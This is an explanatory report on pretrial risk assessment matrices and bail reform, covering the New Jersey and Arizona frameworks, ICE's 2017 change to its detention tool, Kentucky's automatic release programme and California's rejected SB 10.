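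The City of New Orleans uses five levels. A defendant who scores 2 for missing court is placed between Level 1 and Level 4, depending on the score for a new arrest, and a flag for violence moves the defendant up one level. A defendant who scores 6 for missing court is always at Level 5, though officials could have decided that people who miss court but rarely commit crimes need only reminders.

A county's resources also affect the matrix. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, a federal agency that advises local courts, suggests checking whether there is enough of each service for the people who would be assigned to it. A county with three supervision officers may therefore reserve supervision for higher scores than a county with thirty, even if defendants in both pose the same risk.

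The people who design a matrix also choose whether it can recommend detention. APPR's *Promoting Success* advises that it never should, since the scores are meant to help choose conditions of release. The matrices in Virginia and the mid-Atlantic city do recommend detention.

### How the charge can outweigh the score

Many committees and state courts also take the charge into account. In the framework published by Arizona Courts, staff check the charge before they apply the two PSA scores. For robbery, child molestation and several other listed offences, the recommendation is maximum conditions if the judge releases the defendant. Someone charged with robbery gets this recommendation whether both scores are 1 or both are 6.

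New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) has more steps. Certain weapons charges lead directly to "No Release Recommended". Two earlier arrests also lead to that recommendation, at least provisionally, if their charges were still pending at the time of the current offence. Only defendants who get past these steps reach the matrix, and some serious charges then make its recommendation stricter. The PSA already adds points for a pending charge, but under the rule on earlier arrests, two pending cases can determine the preliminary recommendation without the scores.

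The best argument for adding the charge is that a score measures how likely misconduct is, not how bad it would be. A committee could reasonably accept a 10% chance of shoplifting but not a 10% chance of a shooting. But the current charge is a crude guide to that danger. In Virginia, supervised defendants facing violent charges failed less often than others. Adding the charge also gives police and prosecutors more influence over the recommendation, because they choose the charge.

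*Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* (Lowder, Kamara and Kent, 2023) compares matrices from 29 Indiana counties (88.6% of those asked), all of which used the same risk assessment tool. The matrices differed in structure and in the release and supervision options they offered, and they gave more weight to the charge than to the risk level. The study estimates that, if judges follow recommendations at typical rates, the risk assessment explains between 20% and 36% of the variation in decisions.

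That range is a projection from the design of the matrices and assumed rates of agreement, not a measurement of what Indiana judges did. It means that defendants' risk levels alone would account for about 20% to 36% of the differences in how judges treated them, not that the score decides that share of cases. Much of the rest would come from the charge, which a judge could read without any tool.

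Early users of the PSA often had matrices that combined scores with charges. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* is aimed mainly at places that adopted the tool before 2018 and have not updated their practices. Some newer guidance still takes the charge into account. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's sample matrix, from Mesa County, Colorado, presumes detention only for violent felony charges.

### The immigration tool that stopped recommending release

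US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk assessment tool to help decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases continue. These are not criminal bail cases, and the decisions are made by ICE officers, who answer to supervisors, rather than by independent judges. But the example shows what can happen when an agency changes a tool's recommendations while staff keep the formal power to override them.

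Until June 2017, the tool could recommend release, recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. On 5 June, ICE removed the option to recommend release. It also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. After these changes, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. The Intercept (2020) reports that ICE had already removed the option to recommend release on bond in 2015.

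*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions shortly before and after the June change. The share of people ICE released, outright or on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. A slow trend towards detention would not produce such a sudden drop.

Officers could have kept the release rate steady by overriding the tool more often. They overrode it only slightly more, although it now recommended detention for many people it would previously have treated differently. Supervisors then became more likely to overrule officers who chose release, which offset some of the increase in overrides.

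Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain, so they had not been deferring to it in general. By contrast, judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of their tool's recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain their unusual deference on detention. An officer who releases someone against the tool's advice has to convince a supervisor, and after June 2017 supervisors were less likely to agree.

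The study can't show how much of the drop came from the missing recommendation. ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time, so officers saw different predictions as well as different recommendations. Some officers may have detained more people because the new scores made those people look more likely to flee.

Political pressure could also have contributed. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a 2020 working paper, describes the software change as formalising a no-release policy under the Trump administration. If officers had already been told to detain people, the tool may have mattered mainly as a way to enforce those instructions. But an existing policy wouldn't explain why releases fell suddenly in that particular week, which suggests that the software also had an effect of its own.

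APPR advises leaving detention out of the PSA's matrix, so that the matrix can never recommend it, whereas ICE removed release from its tool's recommendations. But removing an option from a tool doesn't always stop people from recommending it. Case managers in the southeastern county that Bechtel and colleagues studied usually recommended detention anyway. They could take their disagreement with the tool to a judge, while a supervisor could overrule an ICE officer who disagreed with it.

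### Release with no judge deciding

Kentucky went further than recommending release and phased in automatic release, called Administrative Release, between 2013 and 2017. From November 2015 until the programme became mandatory in January 2017, each judge could choose whether to use it, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide*.

Defendants had to meet three conditions under the 2017 rules:

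- The arrest was an ordinary one, not, for example, a rearrest or an arrest for missing court.
- Every charge was on a list of non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours, such as shoplifting or driving without insurance.
- A combined PSA score, on a scale from 2 to 12, was below 8.

About 75% of cases met the score requirement, but only 34% met the charge requirement, and 21% met all three requirements. Even here, where the score can lead to release without any human decision, the list of charges excludes far more people than the score cut-off does.

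Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, compares eligible and ineligible defendants in the same counties before and after the programme began. She uses 99 of Kentucky's 120 counties and finds these effects on eligible defendants:

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Release on recognizance (19.8% before) | +50.5 |
| Money bail (32.9% before) | −20.6 |
| Out of jail within a day (76% before) | +13.7 |
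| Missed court | +3.3 |
| New arrest before trial | +0.7, not statistically significant |

Release on recognizance rose by more than money bail fell because many eligible defendants had previously received unsecured bail, which they owe only if they miss court or are arrested again. Eligible defendants' total time in jail fell by about 42%. For each additional missed court appearance, defendants as a group spent 26 fewer days in jail.

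The automatic-release programme cut money bail by 63% among the people it covered, while the 2011 recommendation had cut money bail and detention by only about a fifth among low- and moderate-risk defendants. The two groups differ, and a judge may be easier to persuade about a shoplifter than about someone facing a felony. But before automatic release, judges released only one in five of these low-level defendants on recognizance, despite years of recommendations against money bail.

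Part of the programme's benefit was that people who would otherwise have received unsecured bail got out sooner, without waiting for a judge, and their misconduct hardly changed. Removing money bail led to a clearer increase in misconduct. Among people who would otherwise have had to pay, Albright estimates that 12% of those who would have come to court missed it instead. She also estimates that one additional person was arrested for every 10 spared a longer stay in jail, although the statistical significance of that increase depends on the method.

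These results don't show what would happen if Kentucky automatically released people facing serious charges. The state widened the programme in April 2020 to reduce the spread of COVID-19, and KyPolicy (2020) argues, based on the results, that more people could be released without compromising public safety. But the pandemic changed daily life, policing and court schedules, so the period is a poor test of the wider rules.

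### California's rejected alternative

California passed a much broader law, Senate Bill 10, in 2018. It would have abolished money bail and given pretrial staff the power to release or hold many people until arraignment. California Courts' *Summary of Release and Detention Process Under SB 10 (Bail Reform Legislation)* (2018) sets out how this would have worked. Police or jail staff would have released most people arrested for misdemeanours within 12 hours, without a risk assessment. For others, the outcome depended on the risk level:

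- **Low risk:** staff had to release the person without review by a court.
- **Medium risk:** staff followed a rule written by the local court, which could exclude some medium-risk people but not all of them.
- **High risk:** the person stayed in jail until arraignment.

Many exceptions applied to low- and medium-risk people, including those arrested for a serious or violent felony, those with another case pending, and those with three or more warrants for missing court in the past year. Courts could review some, but not all, of these cases before arraignment.

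The California law put to voters as Proposition 25 gave no numerical cut-offs. The text reproduced in Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 25, Replace Cash Bail with Risk Assessments Referendum (2020)* defines low risk as a "minimal" level of risk, medium as "moderate" and high as "significant". Each court would have chosen a tool from a state-approved list, so a person with a 15% chance of missing court might have been low risk in one county and medium risk in another. Only the first county would have had to release them.

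California Policy Lab's *Prop 25 Would Lead to More People Being Released Before Their Arraignments* (2020) applied the new rules to past cases from two counties. The share of people released before arraignment would have risen from 44% to 59% in San Francisco and from 63% to 66% in Sonoma County. The increase would have been mostly among low- and medium-risk people, while more high-risk people would have stayed in jail until arraignment.

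In a simulation of the law's effects in San Francisco, release before arraignment rose from 35% to 53% for Black defendants, but racial gaps remained because release also rose for other groups. The simulation stops at arraignment. More than 80% of the people still in jail then met at least one condition for a prosecutor to request a detention hearing, so the law's effect on longer detention would have depended heavily on prosecutors.

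The law never took effect. The bail industry forced a referendum, and 56% of voters rejected the law in November 2020. Bail companies opposed it because they stood to lose their business, but some other opponents wanted to end money bail. LAist's *Prop 25 Fails* reports that the ACLU of Southern California and the California NAACP objected that the tools did not filter out racial bias. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 25* (2020) estimated that the new system would cost state and local governments hundreds of millions of dollars a year and save tens of millions on county jails.

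Writing for several civil rights groups in *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, Koepke argued that scores cannot justify detention, because the tools estimate risk without accounting for how much reminders or other help would lower it. He also criticised a proposed rule that courts give scores "significant weight", because nobody had defined the phrase. A judge could comply with the rule while treating the score as nearly decisive in one case and barely relevant in the next.

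### Rules that shift power between the tool and the judge

Automatic release has the strongest evidence behind it, at least for minor charges. Its main drawback is that nobody reviews unusual cases. A Kentucky defendant who meets the criteria is released even if the police report describes a threat that the charge doesn't reflect. The programme also increased missed court dates, so it suits places that would rather accept some missed appearances than jail people to prevent them.

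Requiring written reasons leaves the decision with the judge but makes an override more work. Hausman cites evidence from New York City that when the police department demanded more documentation for street stops, officers made fewer of them, and their searches found contraband more often. That suggests officers dropped some of the weakest stops, and judges might likewise drop their weakest overrides.

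Requiring officials to give reasons for overrides may achieve little if nobody checks those reasons. HSToday reports that inspectors sampled cases in which ICE had released people its tool recommended detaining, and found that staff had not sufficiently justified the decision in 71% of them. The inspectors recommended a formal policy on how officers should document such overrides. Requiring judges to explain only their overrides also gives them an incentive to agree with bad recommendations.

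A cap on overrides, like Virginia's 15% limit for case managers, is harder to ignore. But there is little evidence from Virginia that the cap makes decisions more accurate, and case managers can get around it by changing the score or arguing in the comments. A cap on judges' overrides would be even harder to defend. New York City's judges reject about 70% of recommendations for release on recognizance in violent felony cases, so a 15% cap would give control of most of those decisions to the people who designed the recommendations. Once a judge reached the cap, the next defendant could be denied a justified override because of the judge's decisions in other cases.

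A court could give judges feedback without changing their powers. It could tell each judge how often the people they released returned to court, compared with people released by colleagues with similar cases. Judges may need this, because the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city were not the more experienced ones. But that evidence is indirect, and ordinary feedback would cover only the people judges released. The city's less accurate judges already released fewer people after hearing about one shocking case, so more reports of that kind could make them harsher without making them more accurate. Figures for large groups, including how many people with a given score return to court, would be safer than a list of individual failures.

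Legislators can also abandon the tools and write presumptions into law. Koepke's coalition preferred to strengthen the presumption of release and give every defendant a meaningful hearing. New York's 2020 law ended money bail and detention for most misdemeanours and many non-violent felonies (Prison Policy Initiative, *Releasing people pretrial doesn’t harm public safety*, 2020). Release on recognizance in non-violent felony cases then rose substantially in New York City, whereas the city's more lenient tool had brought little change on its own.

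In 2023, Illinois became the first state to end money bail completely. Campaigners there wanted fixed rules because judges had kept using their discretion to undo earlier reforms. A study by Sims, cited by Albright, found that the daily jail population fell by 16% to 18%, which was less than expected because judges can still order detention outright.

The main objection to presumptions is that they usually depend on the charge and ignore other differences in risk. A first-time defendant gets the same starting point as someone who faces the same charge and has missed ten court dates. Legislators can also write presumptions in favour of detention. California's rejected law would have released some defendants automatically, but it would also have presumed detention before trial for anyone charged with a violent felony, whatever their score.
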